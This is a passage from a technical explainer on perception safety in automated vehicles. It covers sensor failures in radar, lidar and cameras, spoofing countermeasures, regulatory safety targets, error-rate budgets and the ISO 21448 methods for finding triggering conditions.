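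A mirrored ghost also moves in the wrong direction. If the pedestrian walks from the kerb towards a building, the ghost behind the wall moves towards the road, and a tracker that does not account for the wall may predict that it will move in front of the car. Software can reject an object that appears inside a building, but it cannot reject a ghost behind a parked car or a guard rail by location alone, because a real person could be there.

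Kraus and colleagues labelled about 100,000 radar points as ghosts caused by reflections and 600,000 as real objects. They recorded the data with a stationary car near reflective surfaces, so the ratio overstates how common ghosts are in ordinary driving. Reflections can also be useful, because they sometimes reveal a car hidden behind another car or a pedestrian around a corner.

Radars on other cars can also interfere with a car's own radar. An echo travels to the object and back, so its power falls with the fourth power of the distance. The power of a signal arriving directly from another radar falls only with the square, so it can be much stronger than the echo from a pedestrian. Most automotive radars transmit chirps, signals whose frequency rises steadily, and compare each incoming signal with the chirp they are sending. For an echo, the frequency difference is constant and indicates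 the distance. If another radar's chirp rises at the same rate, the difference is also constant, and the radar can detect an object that isn't there. If it rises at a different rate, the difference sweeps across many frequencies and adds noise at many distances. Sixteen times as much noise halves the distance at which the radar can detect an object.

*Automotive Radar Performance in Environments with Multiple Interference Sources* (Longman, Mardiks and colleagues, 2026), a General Motors study, simulated interference between radars on a six-lane motorway with up to seven radars per vehicle. In light traffic, the radar detected its target in over 95% of attempts. In denser traffic with many radars, the rate fell below 20%. Detection was worse in medium traffic than in heavy traffic, because in heavy traffic other vehicles blocked more of the interfering signals.

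The group also exposed real radars to up to 30 others in a test chamber and outdoors, and the measurements agreed with the simulation to within about 1.5 decibels. This agreement supports the simulation's physics but not its assumptions about future traffic. Longman and colleagues consider today's interference manageable. The most effective countermeasure gave each radar its own slots in time and frequency, which would require manufacturers to coordinate their systems. Randomly varying the pauses between chirps made almost no difference because the simulated radars already differed from one another.

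### Lidar

Fog droplets are between about 1 and 40 thousandths of a millimetre across. They are far smaller than a radar's wavelength, so radar waves pass almost unchanged, but they scatter the much shorter waves of lidar strongly. The light has to cross the fog twice, and the remaining share of the clear-air signal from a distance R is

exp(−2aR)

where a measures the fog's density like β in the camera formula. With a = 0.03 per metre, again a visibility of about 100 metres, the lidar receives exp(−3), or about 5% of the clear-air signal, from an object 50 metres away. From 100 metres it receives exp(−6), or 0.25%. With the braking values assumed for the van scene, a car at 100 km/h needs 54 metres to stop, so its lidar would have to detect a stopped car from 4% of the normal signal.

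The droplets also send light straight back to the sensor. A typical lidar reports only the two or three strongest echoes of each beam, so a strong reflection from fog can displace a weak one from a car. *Fog-FWL* (Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a car park, using a fog machine and vehicles placed 10 to 20 metres from a lidar that recorded the complete returning signal. In the hardest condition, the fog reduced the average echo from the vehicles to less than 40% of its normal strength, and the vehicle's echo was among the three strongest for only 34.9% of the beams aimed at it. It was among the two strongest for 25.5%, compared with 79.7% in the easiest condition.

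Natural fog with a = 0.03 would leave 41% of the signal from 15 metres, so the hardest condition did not need an extreme loss of light. However, the machine produced dense patches in front of the vehicles, which probably reflected more light than an even fog with the same total loss, so the percentages cannot be applied directly to a foggy motorway. They do show that the conversion to echoes can discard a signal the receiver recorded, and an evaluator who examines only the finished point cloud would not notice the loss.

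Fog can cause false detections as well as hide objects. *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023) describes a ring of false points around a lidar in fog. If the software classifies these points as an obstacle, the car may brake unnecessarily.

Whether rain affects radar or lidar more depends on which effects are counted. *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (2023) calculated that rain weakens radar signals more than lidar signals, though neither by much. *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* measured a much greater loss of information for lidar than for radar, even in light rain. The calculation covers only the signal lost as it travels through the rain, while the measurement also includes other effects, such as puddles that deflect the beams. The effect of rain also depends on distance. In chamber tests described in *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse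 Weather Conditions* (2021), lidar still detected objects 24 metres away in artificial rain of 30 and 80 millimetres per hour, and the heavier rain mainly changed the amount of noise.

Traffic on a wet road throws up spray, which can form a dense cloud behind a lorry even after the rain has stopped. The cloud hides vehicles ahead and can look like an object moving with the traffic. *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021) cites experiments with sensors at the roadside and in following cars, in which spray weakened signals and added false points more in lidar than in radar.

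Snow affects lidar similarly, and it also changes the shape of objects when it settles on them. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) cites a study in which vehicle detection fell by up to 50% in heavy snow. That study combined datasets from different lidars, so some of the drop may come from the change of sensor.

Some surfaces cause lidar errors in clear weather. A matt surface that reflects 5% of the light returns a sixteenth as much as one that reflects 80%. The returning light falls with the square of the distance, so a lidar that can detect the bright surface up to 200 metres away can detect the dark one only up to about 50 metres away. Glass and still water reflect most of a slanting beam away from the sensor, which leaves a gap in the point cloud. If the deflected beam hits a car and returns along the same path, the lidar places a ghost car behind the glass.

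A stationary lidar with an all-round view can often identify such a ghost by comparing it with the real object. *Ghost-FWL* (2026) points out that this rarely works for a moving car, because many automotive lidars cover only 80 to 120 degrees and the real object is often out of view.

Road signs and number plates are retroreflectors, which send light back towards its source. Their echo can be so strong that light spreads inside the lidar, an effect called blooming. In tests with a commercial lidar, *Ghosts in the Point Clouds* (2026) found phantom points and ghost objects that hid real ones.

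A strong echo can also distort the measured distance. Some lidars count single photons, and each detector element briefly cannot register another photon after detecting one. In the sensor that *VisionSIM* (2026) used to record a retroreflective stop sign, this dead time was about 11 nanoseconds, equivalent to 1.65 metres in measured distance. Detecting early photons from the sign prevents the detector from registering later ones, which makes the sign appear slightly too close and too dim. A weak echo from a person standing just behind the sign could be lost in the same interval.

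Lidar detectors can also miss a person even when the beams clearly hit them. Kuznietsov and colleagues found that detectors missed standing, sitting and lying pedestrians more often than walking ones. One possible reason is that a person standing still can look like a post when the point cloud has only a few points and no colour. An average detection rate for pedestrians can hide this weakness, which would matter most for someone lying on the road after a crash.

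### Conditions that weaken several sensors

The table shows how much each condition can impair a sensor by hiding objects or creating ghost objects. The ratings are rough judgements based on the physics and the studies above, and may differ for a particular vehicle.

| Condition | Camera | Radar | Lidar | Several sensors at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | Strong | None | Slight | No |
| Darkness | Strong | None | None | No |
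| Dark clothing at night | Strong | None | Moderate | **Yes** |
| Dense fog | Strong | Slight | Strong | **Yes** |
| Heavy rain | Moderate | Slight | Moderate | **Yes** |
| Spray behind a lorry | Strong | Slight | Strong | **Yes** |
| Heavy snowfall | Strong | Slight | Strong | **Yes** |
| Mud, ice or water on the sensor covers | Strong | Moderate | Strong | **Yes** |
| Person half hidden by a vehicle | Strong | Moderate | Strong | **Yes** |
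| Stopped car among stationary objects | None | Strong | None | No |
| Walls and guard rails | None | Strong | None | No |
| Many other radars nearby | None | Strong | None | No |
| Large glass surfaces | Slight | Slight | Strong | No |
| Retroreflective signs | Slight | None | Strong | No |

Two conditions can also combine so that no sensor works well. In dense fog, the camera and lidar may both miss a stopped car, leaving only the radar, whose software tends to filter out stationary objects. Testing each sensor in fog and separately testing with stopped cars in clear weather would not reveal this problem. How much safety a second sensor adds depends on how often the sensors fail together, which is called the error correlation.

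Simulation can hide the same weakness. Panwar and colleagues found that adding radar improved detection at every fog density, but their simulated fog did not affect the radar data. This is reasonable for fog in the air, but it leaves out the film of water on the radar's cover that can weaken the signal in the same weather.

### Hardware, calibration and software faults

Weather and difficult surfaces affect even working sensors, but sensors can also break, shift out of position or deliver their data late. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) sort all these causes into the same five categories for cameras, radar and lidar in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*. They also published a toolkit of 94 routines that add the effects to recorded data, including 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar.

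| Category | Example | Routines | Main standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Ageing laser with less power | 26 | ISO 26262 |
| Environmental | Fog, glare, dirt, radar ghosts | 34 | ISO 21448 |
| Calibration | Sensor knocked out of alignment | 9 | ISO 26262 |
| Software | Late, frozen or missing data | 16 | ISO 26262 |
| Synergistic | Cracked lens that lets in moisture | 9 | Both |

The assignment to standards is approximate. For instance, a sensor that drifts out of alignment as it ages may fall under either standard, depending on the safety analysis. The synergistic category is the least certain because Possenti and colleagues derived its entries by combining single faults rather than by observing failures on the road.

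Sensor fusion often relies on redundancy, assuming that sensors fail independently and that their measurements fit together. This approach works fairly well when the sun blinds a camera but the radar continues to measure distance. However, a calibration or software fault can make the combined data wrong while each sensor still appears to work normally.

If a knock turns the lidar by half a degree, its point cloud remains sharp and complete but shifts a pedestrian 100 metres away by 0.87 metres to one side. If the camera and lidar software each output a sideways standard deviation of 0.2 metres, the two positions differ by 3.1 times the standard deviation of their difference. A tracker with the usual three-sigma check would treat them as two objects. If it also required both sensors to confirm an object, it would reject the pedestrian even though both had detected them.

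Timing faults have a similar effect. The tracker normally uses time stamps to correct for delays. But if the lidar's data arrive 0.4 seconds late and are stamped with the time of arrival instead of the time of measurement, the environment model places a car approaching at 20 metres per second 8 metres too far away. A frozen camera image, as in the earlier memory chip example, passes any check of sharpness and brightness.

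The argument has limits, because a disagreement between two sensors at least shows that something is wrong. A third sensor may let the software work out which one has shifted. Possenti and colleagues recommend comparing sensors to find calibration faults, and checking time stamps and the order of frames to find software faults. A fault is harder to detect when it affects both sensors in the same way. If a camera and a lidar sit on the same roof bracket and the bracket bends by one degree, both place a pedestrian too far to the same side, so their readings still agree. A radar in the bumper may measure direction too coarsely to expose the error.

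Possenti and colleagues argue this case without measuring how often fusion fails. Their published examples show one fault at a time in single frames from the Boreas driving dataset. The toolkit lets a tester set a fault's duration and choose from four levels of severity, and it labels every altered frame with the fault. Its timing routine can delay a frame by up to eight frames, which is 0.8 seconds for the camera and lidar in Boreas and 2 seconds for its slower radar.

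The group did not calibrate the severity levels against damaged sensors, so "severe" does not correspond to a measured amount of dirt or wear. A test with the toolkit can show that a fusion network reacts badly to a misaligned lidar, but not how often that will happen on the road. The toolkit also processes camera, radar and lidar data separately, so a tester simulating a bent bracket has to coordinate the faults across the sensors.

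### Deliberate interference

People can also cause errors on purpose. False signals sent to a lidar or radar, known as spoofing, can make the sensor detect objects that aren't there or mask the echo of a real one. People can also alter the object itself, for example by putting stickers on a road sign. The camera still records the sign correctly, but the network may assign it the wrong class.

Researchers have demonstrated parts of such attacks outdoors. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) compared lidar recordings from the same vehicle positions with and without a mirror nearby, and found clusters of false points when the mirror was present. False points endanger a car only if its software accepts them as an object and the planner reacts, so these measurements do not show how a complete vehicle with several sensors would respond. Other researchers have misled image classifiers with altered road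 signs, including in video from moving cars. A vehicle that also checks signs against a map may be harder to mislead.

Distance driven without an attack is weak evidence about this risk, because an attacker can choose the place and time at which the system is weakest. Developers can make spoofing harder by varying a lidar's pulses unpredictably, so that the receiver can reject light that does not match the pulses sent. This does not help against a mirror, which returns the lidar's own pulses. Comparing the lidar with the camera and radar can expose false objects created by spoofing or mirrors, but requiring a second sensor to confirm every object would also remove a real pedestrian whom only one sensor had detected.

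## Setting the safety target for the vehicle and its perception

Every sensor fails in some situations, and sensor fusion removes only some of the resulting errors, so no environment model can be expected to be free of errors. Developers therefore need an acceptance criterion, which is a stated level of risk or performance that they must show the system meets. They usually set a criterion for the whole vehicle first, because a wrong entry in an object list can cause harm only when the vehicle acts on it, and then work out how often perception may fail.

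### How safe is safe enough

In 2017, the German government's Ethics Commission on automated driving set out an influential rule that approving automated systems is justifiable only if it promises at least a reduction in harm compared with human driving (quoted in Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018, *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*). The Commission called this a positive risk balance. Because the rule compares total harm, it can allow a vehicle that causes crashes no human driver would cause, as long as the vehicle prevents more harm than it adds.

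The UN draft rules require an automated vehicle to be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This is normally stricter than a comparison with the average driver, because crash statistics include drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths over a certain distance, but would cause only 70 if all of them were careful and competent. An automated fleet that caused 80 deaths over the same distance would have a positive risk balance but still fail the UN's test.

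British health and safety law requires companies to make risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Under a 1949 court ruling, a company may leave out a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose an extra radar costs £200 per car, or £20 million for a fleet of 100,000. If it prevents ten deaths over the life of the fleet, it costs £2 million per death prevented, and the developer would struggle to justify leaving it out, even if the cars were already safer than human drivers. If it is expected to prevent only 0.1 deaths, the cost rises to £200 million per death prevented, and the developer has a good case for leaving it out. ALARP doesn't set a fixed level of safety, so regulators who use it usually add an upper limit on risk that applies whatever the cost.

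French railway engineers require a new system to be *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), meaning at least as good overall as a comparable existing system. A driverless shuttle that replaces a bus line would be compared with buses and their professional drivers. Buses have a lower death rate per passenger-kilometre than cars, so the shuttle would face a stricter target than a driverless car.

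Vehicle safety standards use a fifth answer, the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 26262, as quoted by Berk and colleagues, defines a risk as unreasonable if society's moral concepts make it unacceptable in a certain context. This sets no specific level of risk, so a developer needs another criterion to make it testable. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) supplies one by defining unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk, for occupants and other road users, that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A manufacturer's promise of "no unreasonable risk" may therefore mean different things under the standard and under EU law.

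Berk and colleagues report that most authors start from the risk society already accepts from human drivers, but add that the debate should consider biases in how people perceive risk. People tend to tolerate more risk in activities they choose and control, such as driving, than in those others impose on them. If this is merely a bias, a stricter target for automated vehicles could delay a technology that saves lives. But matching human drivers is not enough if the difference reflects a fair objection to being put at risk without consent.

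### What a comparison with human drivers leaves open

A "careful" driver may be one who reacts quickly or one who slows down in advance. In the van scene, a human driver who needs one second to begin braking would cover 14 of the 15 metres at full speed and hit the pedestrian at about 48 km/h. The automated car did better than this driver, hitting the pedestrian at 37 km/h after detecting them half a second late. But a careful driver might pass the parked van at 30 km/h and, with the same one-second reaction time, stop after 12.7 metres, so the automated car failed by comparison. Waymo's comparison after the Santa Monica crash has the same ambiguity. Its model predicted that a fully attentive driver would have hit the child at a higher speed, but a careful driver might have approached the school at less than 17 mph.

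A positive risk balance also needs a way to add up different harms. If a fleet reduces deaths from 10 to 8 a year but raises serious injuries from 100 to 130, the balance is positive only if one death counts for more than 15 serious injuries. None of the five answers includes such a weighting.

Regulators also have to decide whose harm counts. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describe a proposal by an expert from Sentient Futures to count animals as road users under the UN rules. The draft already listed animal behaviour among the things vehicles must handle, but some experts asked whether the change would oblige vehicles to respond to insects, and the experts postponed the decision.

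Total risk can fall while some of it shifts from one group to another. Suppose total deaths fall from 10 to 8, but pedestrian deaths rise from 2 to 4. The passengers chose the ride and benefit from it, while the pedestrians did neither. The change saves two lives overall, but it fails a fairness standard that no group should end up worse off. The EU definition refers to the overall level of risk, so it seems to permit such a shift. Perception developers directly affect how risk is distributed, because lowering the detection threshold reduces the risk to pedestrians but increases it for people in the cars behind, as the vehicle brakes more often for objects that aren't there.

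Finally, a criterion has to specify how certain the evidence must be. In one example, Berk and colleagues require a probability of at least 95% that the true accident rate is below the target. Suppose the data support only a 60% probability that a fleet is safer than human drivers. Supporters of early release can argue that waiting will probably lead to more deaths. Opponents can reply that a mistake would affect thousands of cars at once, because they all run the same software, and that pedestrians cannot opt out. The required certainty also greatly affects how much testing is needed.

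### What the law requires in late 2026

EU law comes closest to setting a numerical target. Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, on a predefined route or while parking. Its definition of operational safety expressly includes hazards from false or missed detections. A note to its technical requirements gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion, though manufacturers may use other measures.

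This is one death in ten million hours, or one in 500 million kilometres at an average of 50 km/h. At 25 km/h, the same hourly rate allows one death in 250 million kilometres, so an hourly target allows more deaths per kilometre for slower vehicles. Neither figure is a limit on perception errors.

For automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits the car to 30 km/h and requires it to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path, including those that cut in or cross. As written, this requirement leaves no acceptable error rate. In the tests, the car has to stop for the "smallest relevant object" placed, for example, behind a bend or at the foot of a ramp.

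However, the regulation defines this object as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, and the manufacturer specifies it. The definition includes no minimum size, so read literally, it would allow a system that cannot detect a crawling toddler to take the test with a larger dummy. The approval authority can close this gap because it sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand more tests.

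The UN rules set principles and leave numerical targets to manufacturers and authorities. They require audited safety management, credible test environments and monitoring after release, and UN News (2026) reports that performance must be at least as good as a competent human driver's. According to the session reports published by GlobalAutoRegs, the rules rely more on these measures and on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, than on strict pass/fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, also finds no single performance threshold.

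This approach lets the criterion suit the vehicle, but two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. A guidance document should make their interpretations more consistent. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft that still needed restructuring before a UN meeting in September.

The UN forum adopted the rules in June 2026 under two treaties with different legal effects. As The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains, countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, while the 1998 agreement has no mutual recognition. The US, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement. The regulation under the 1958 agreement, which will be number 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, and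 the regulation takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines two of the five answers. It requires the government to write safety principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and so that road safety in Great Britain is better than it would be without these vehicles. In 2025 the government announced that it would implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

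The US has no federal standard for how well an automated vehicle must drive. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal rules for equipment such as brakes and lights, and the regulator can require a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk. The vote in Geneva does not change this automatically. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country must first follow its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and asks the public about conflicts with existing US standards.

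Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China's industry ministry is also still drafting mandatory national standards for Level 3 systems, which may ask a human to take over, and Level 4 systems, which need no human within their ODD. These standards will build on the UN text and contain more detailed technical requirements.

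| Jurisdiction or text | Principle | Numerical risk criterion | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | No more risk than manual driving in comparable services | Indicative, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour | In force for certain uses; the EU is lifting its limit of 1,500 registrations a year per vehicle type, starting with valet parking |
| UN Regulation 185 | No unreasonable risk; at least a competent and careful driver | No single figure | Objection period runs until the end of January 2027 |
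| UN global technical regulation | Same as Regulation 185 | No single figure | Adopted; each country decides how to apply it |
| UK | Careful and competent drivers; better road safety overall | None in the Act | Act passed, but not fully implemented |
| US | No unreasonable risk, under general vehicle law | None | No federal performance standard for automated driving |
| China | National standards in preparation | Not yet set | Drafting |

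### Dividing the target between functions

None of these laws tells a perception team how many pedestrians its software may miss. Berk and colleagues, who worked at the Technical University of Munich and Audi, show how to derive such a figure. They treat the vehicle as a chain of three functions: perception, planning and actuation (steering and braking). The vehicle fails if at least one function makes a safety-critical error that leads to an accident, so for rare errors

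λ(vehicle) ≈ λ(perception) + λ(planning) + λ(actuation)

where each λ is a rate of safety-critical errors per hour. The formula does not say how to split the total. A developer might give actuation a tenth of it, because carmakers have long experience with brakes, and divide the rest between perception and planning. If perception then misses its target, the developer can give it a larger share only by making another function safer.

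The group uses a purely hypothetical target for the vehicle of 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per hour, or one per billion hours. Civil aviation applies this figure to catastrophic accidents. It is a hundred times stricter than the EU's indicative figure, and the group notes that less strict targets could still be acceptable to society.

### From an hourly rate to an error probability

Detectors do not produce errors per hour directly. In each short period, a detector either reports an object or does not. Berk and colleagues describe its performance with two probabilities:

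POD = Pr(D = 1 | Obj = 1)

PFA = Pr(D = 1 | Obj = 0)

The probability of detection (POD) is the chance that the system reports an object (D = 1) when a real one is present (Obj = 1). The probability of false alarm (PFA) is the chance that it reports an object when none is present. An environment model contains many objects, so the group applies these definitions to a limited area, where Obj = 1 means that at least one real object is present. The area has to be small because if it contains two pedestrians and the system reports only one, this still counts as a successful detection.

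To obtain hourly rates, the group multiplies each error probability by the share of time in which that error is possible and divides by the length of a time window, Δt:

λ(false negative) = (1 − POD) · Pr(Obj = 1) / Δt

λ(false positive) = PFA · Pr(Obj = 0) / Δt

The window comes from a common rule in perception software, which accepts an object only after several successive measurements confirm it. With three measurements 0.1 seconds apart, for example, Δt would be 0.3 seconds. The group assumes that only errors lasting at least this long can become dangerous.

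Small error probabilities can produce many errors, because an hour contains 7,200 half-second windows. Suppose an object is in the area 10% of the time, the POD is 99% and the PFA is 0.1%. The formulas give 7.2 false negatives and 6.5 false positives per hour. If the developer lowers the detection threshold so that the POD rises to 99.9% and the PFA to 1%, the false negatives fall to 0.7 per hour but the false positives rise to 65.

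For their worked example, Berk and colleagues allow 10⁻⁹ false negatives and 10⁻⁹ false positives per hour, with a window of 0.5 seconds. They set both Pr(Obj = 1) and Pr(Obj = 0) to 1. These cannot both be true, but each choice makes its own requirement stricter. The allowed probability of either error is then

10⁻⁹ per hour × 0.5 s / (3600 s per hour) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ per window

This is one error in 7.2 trillion windows, so the POD would have to be at least 99.999999999986%. In Kuznietsov and colleagues' comparison on nuScenes, the best lidar detector missed 15% of pedestrians, about a trillion times the allowed share. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the benchmark counts single moments and includes distant pedestrians who were in no danger. Still, a benchmark score of this kind cannot show that a system meets the target.

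The example is also too lenient if 10⁻⁹ is the target for the whole vehicle, because false negatives and false positives at 10⁻⁹ each add up to twice that target, even before counting failures in planning and actuation. If a developer gave perception half of the vehicle's target and split that half equally between the two kinds of error, each kind would have to meet a target of 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ per window.

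A detector can meet a very low limit on failures per window with a much higher miss rate per camera frame if its misses are sufficiently independent. At ten frames per second, a window of 0.5 seconds contains five frames. If misses in successive frames were independent, a detector that missed an object in 0.27% of frames would miss it in all five with a probability of 0.0027⁵, or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. But successive misses are rarely independent, as the umbrella example showed. If each miss is followed by another with a probability of 90%, the detector can start a series of misses in only about 2 × 10⁻¹³ of frames to achieve the same probability per window. Whether a good detector can meet the target therefore depends heavily on how persistent its errors are assumed to be.

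### Does every error cause a crash?

The conversion treats every false negative or false positive that lasts for the whole window as a safety-critical error, although many are harmless in context. If only one lasting error in a thousand led to a fatal crash, the allowed error probability would rise from 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ to 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. If, in addition, an object was in the relevant area only 1% of the time, the allowed probability of missing it would rise to 1.4 × 10⁻⁸.

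These factors need evidence of their own, and averaging them across conditions can understate the risk. Suppose a car spends 99% of its driving time in clear weather, where it makes one perception error per hour and each error has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash. It spends the other 1% in fog, where it makes 100 errors per hour and each has a one-in-ten-thousand chance. The true crash rate is about 10⁻⁴ per hour, nearly all of it from fog. Multiplying the average error rate by the time-averaged chance of a crash gives about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 25 times too low. A developer who wants credit for harmless errors therefore has to calculate the risk separately for each condition.

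The calculation misses some dangerous errors. In the van scene, an extra delay of 0.4 seconds would cause a collision at about 33 km/h, even though the delay is shorter than the window. The calculation also covers only whether an object exists, so a wrong walking speed does not change the POD. A perception target therefore has to include a margin for errors in position, speed and class.

The calculation also sets the same limit for false positives and false negatives, although their consequences can differ. Developers can set separate limits if they can show how often each kind of error leads to death or injury in the ODD.

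### Do the functions fail separately?

The three rates can be added even if perception, planning and actuation do not fail independently. If a power failure disables perception and braking at once, the sum counts one accident twice and overstates the risk. Berk and colleagues therefore describe the sum as erring on the safe side.

But the sum can understate the risk when no function fails on its own. Suppose the planner leaves a margin of 0.3 seconds for delays. Perception reports a pedestrian 0.2 seconds late, and cold brakes add another 0.2 seconds. Each delay is within its function's specification, but together they exceed the margin and the car hits the pedestrian. None of the three error rates includes this crash. Engineers can avoid this by dividing the 0.3 seconds between the functions and counting any delay beyond a function's share as an error.

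The perception rate also depends on the planner, because the speed it sets determines whether a late detection causes a crash. A software update that makes the car drive faster past parked vans can raise λ(perception) even if the sensors and networks stay the same. In an end-to-end driving network, perception and planning have no clear boundary, so a developer cannot assign them separate rates in this way.

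Berk and colleagues then divide the perception target among individual sensors, assuming late fusion with k-out-of-n voting. How much this relaxes the requirement for each sensor depends on how correlated the sensors' errors are and how many sensors are working at a given moment. To handle periods when darkness or dirt weakens a sensor, they suggest restricting when the car may drive itself, fixing the cause with lights or cleaning systems, or basing the calculation on fewer sensors for part of the time.

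Cassel, Bergenhem and colleagues (2020), in *On Perception Safety Requirements and Multi Sensor Systems for Automated Driving Systems*, call such partial overlap "incomplete redundancy" and propose making each sensor responsible for a defined part of the information. A driver assistance system can switch itself off when a sensor fails and leave the driving to a human. They point out that a Level 4 vehicle cannot rely on this, so its remaining sensors have to provide enough information for it to keep driving or stop safely.

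## Listing the conditions to test and judging coverage

A perception target applies to the whole ODD, so a developer has to know which conditions within it make errors more likely. In the earlier fog example, a test programme without fog would have missed almost all the risk. ISO 21448 contains a procedure for finding such conditions and for judging the risk from those that nobody has found.

### The ISO 21448 procedure

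*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on safety analysis for automated driving, goes through the procedure clause by clause. The table shows the procedure applied to the pedestrian behind the van.

| Clause | What the engineers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Describe the function, its ODD and its design | City streets, up to 50 km/h, day and night, with camera, radar and lidar |
| 6 | Identify hazards and set acceptance criteria | The car hits a pedestrian; a maximum rate for such crashes |
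| 7 | Identify performance limits and triggering conditions, and estimate the risk | The camera misses pedestrians in front of a low sun |
| 8 | Change the function if the risk is too high | The car slows down when it drives towards a low sun |
| 9 | Plan verification and validation | A choice of track tests, simulations and road tests |
| 10 | Test the known hazardous scenarios | A dummy steps out from behind a van at sunset |
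| 11 | Search for unknown hazardous scenarios | Test drives in many districts and seasons |
| 12 | Evaluate the remaining risk | A comparison with the criteria from clause 6 |

If the risk does not meet the criteria at any of these stages, the engineers return to clause 8 and change the system.

Clause 7 also covers gaps in the specification, such as a missing requirement to expect children near a school. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) groups these gaps and performance limits together as functional insufficiencies. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a radar whose field of view is too narrow for bends. On a bend of radius R, a car at distance s along the road appears about s/(2R) radians to the side. If the radar covers 5 degrees (0.087 radians) on each side and the radius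 is 300 metres, it cannot detect a car more than 52 metres ahead, but stopping from 100 km/h takes 54 metres. The narrow field of view is the insufficiency, and a stopped car on a bend is the triggering condition.

The standard divides scenarios into four classes, depending on whether the developers know them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The system detects a pedestrian in daylight on a dry street | The team knows that a low sun hides pedestrians |
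| Unknown | An untested type of pushchair that the system would detect | An untested costume that makes the system miss a person |

Testing moves scenarios from the bottom row to the top, and changes to the function move them from right to left. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, the main goal is to shrink the set of unknown hazardous scenarios. The standard's criterion is whether the likelihood of encountering one is "sufficiently small". It sets no figure but suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk. A second edition is at an early stage. ISS, the Serbian standards body, lists 3 July 2026 as the start date for work on the draft.

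### Finding triggering conditions

One way to find conditions to test is a hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. Experts divide a system into parts and apply guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than" to every property of each part. For the light in a street, "no" could mean an unlit road, "more" a low sun, and "other than" an ambulance's flashing blue lights. The guide words make it harder to skip a case, but the experts still have to imagine what each word could mean.

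Kuznietsov and colleagues describe CV-HAZOP, in which Zendel and colleagues applied this method to a generic camera system. Zendel's group then marked the hazards in public datasets and counted the pixels that several stereo vision programs got wrong. The group later extended the analysis to lidar and found hazards that affect both cameras and lidar, such as transparent objects. The list of hazards also applies to neural networks, but the error rates do not, because the stereo programs were conventional software.

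Linnhoff and colleagues drew up PerCoLLECT, a cause-and-effect tree for camera, radar and lidar. It follows the signal from emission to the identification of an object. For lidar in spray, a branch might run from droplets to scattered light, false points and finally a ghost object. The tree can expose causes that sensors share. For example, water on the sensor covers would appear in the branches of all three. It does not show how often these causes will make a given detector fail.

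Many teams begin with lists of triggering conditions drawn up by experts. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) sorts such conditions into five groups: weather and light, infrastructure, interference such as disturbed communication, other road users, and the vehicle's own behaviour. Each listed condition is only a candidate, and *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) describes how to confirm it by running the same scenario with and without the condition and comparing the results. Repeating the test with the condition at several strengths also shows where the effect begins, such as the rainfall at which a detector starts to miss pedestrians. According to the paper, nobody can cover all possible conditions by hand.

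Recorded drives can reveal conditions that experts left out. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) used data from a test car with four lidars. Two experts first drew a Bayesian network, a diagram of which factors influence which others, and a program then calculated its probabilities from 80% of the data. The network linked missed objects to factors such as occlusion, reflections and weather.

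The program then searched the other 20% for surprising results. For each object, it looked up how probable the result (missed or detected) was under the recorded conditions. The experts examined a scene if more than 5% of its objects had results among the rarest 5%. On average, they examined about 3.7% of the test scenes. In one run, they looked at 62 scenes with surprising results for missed objects and found a possible new condition in 33 of them. The candidates included dense traffic, unusual vehicle sizes and cars loaded on a trailer. Some of the surprising results were due to errors in the reference labels.

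To test a candidate condition, Adee and colleagues added it to the network and counted the surprising scenes again. Adding traffic density reduced them by about 25% for missed objects and by about 50% for occlusion, which makes sense because vehicles in dense traffic hide one another. Adding whether a vehicle was parked, stopped or moving increased the number by 29%, so the experts rejected it. The effect of city driving remained unclear because only 863 of about 200,000 data points came from urban roads. Adee and colleagues concede that they cannot show their list is complete. No method of this kind can find a condition that is missing from the recordings.

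### The 2024 study of influencing factors

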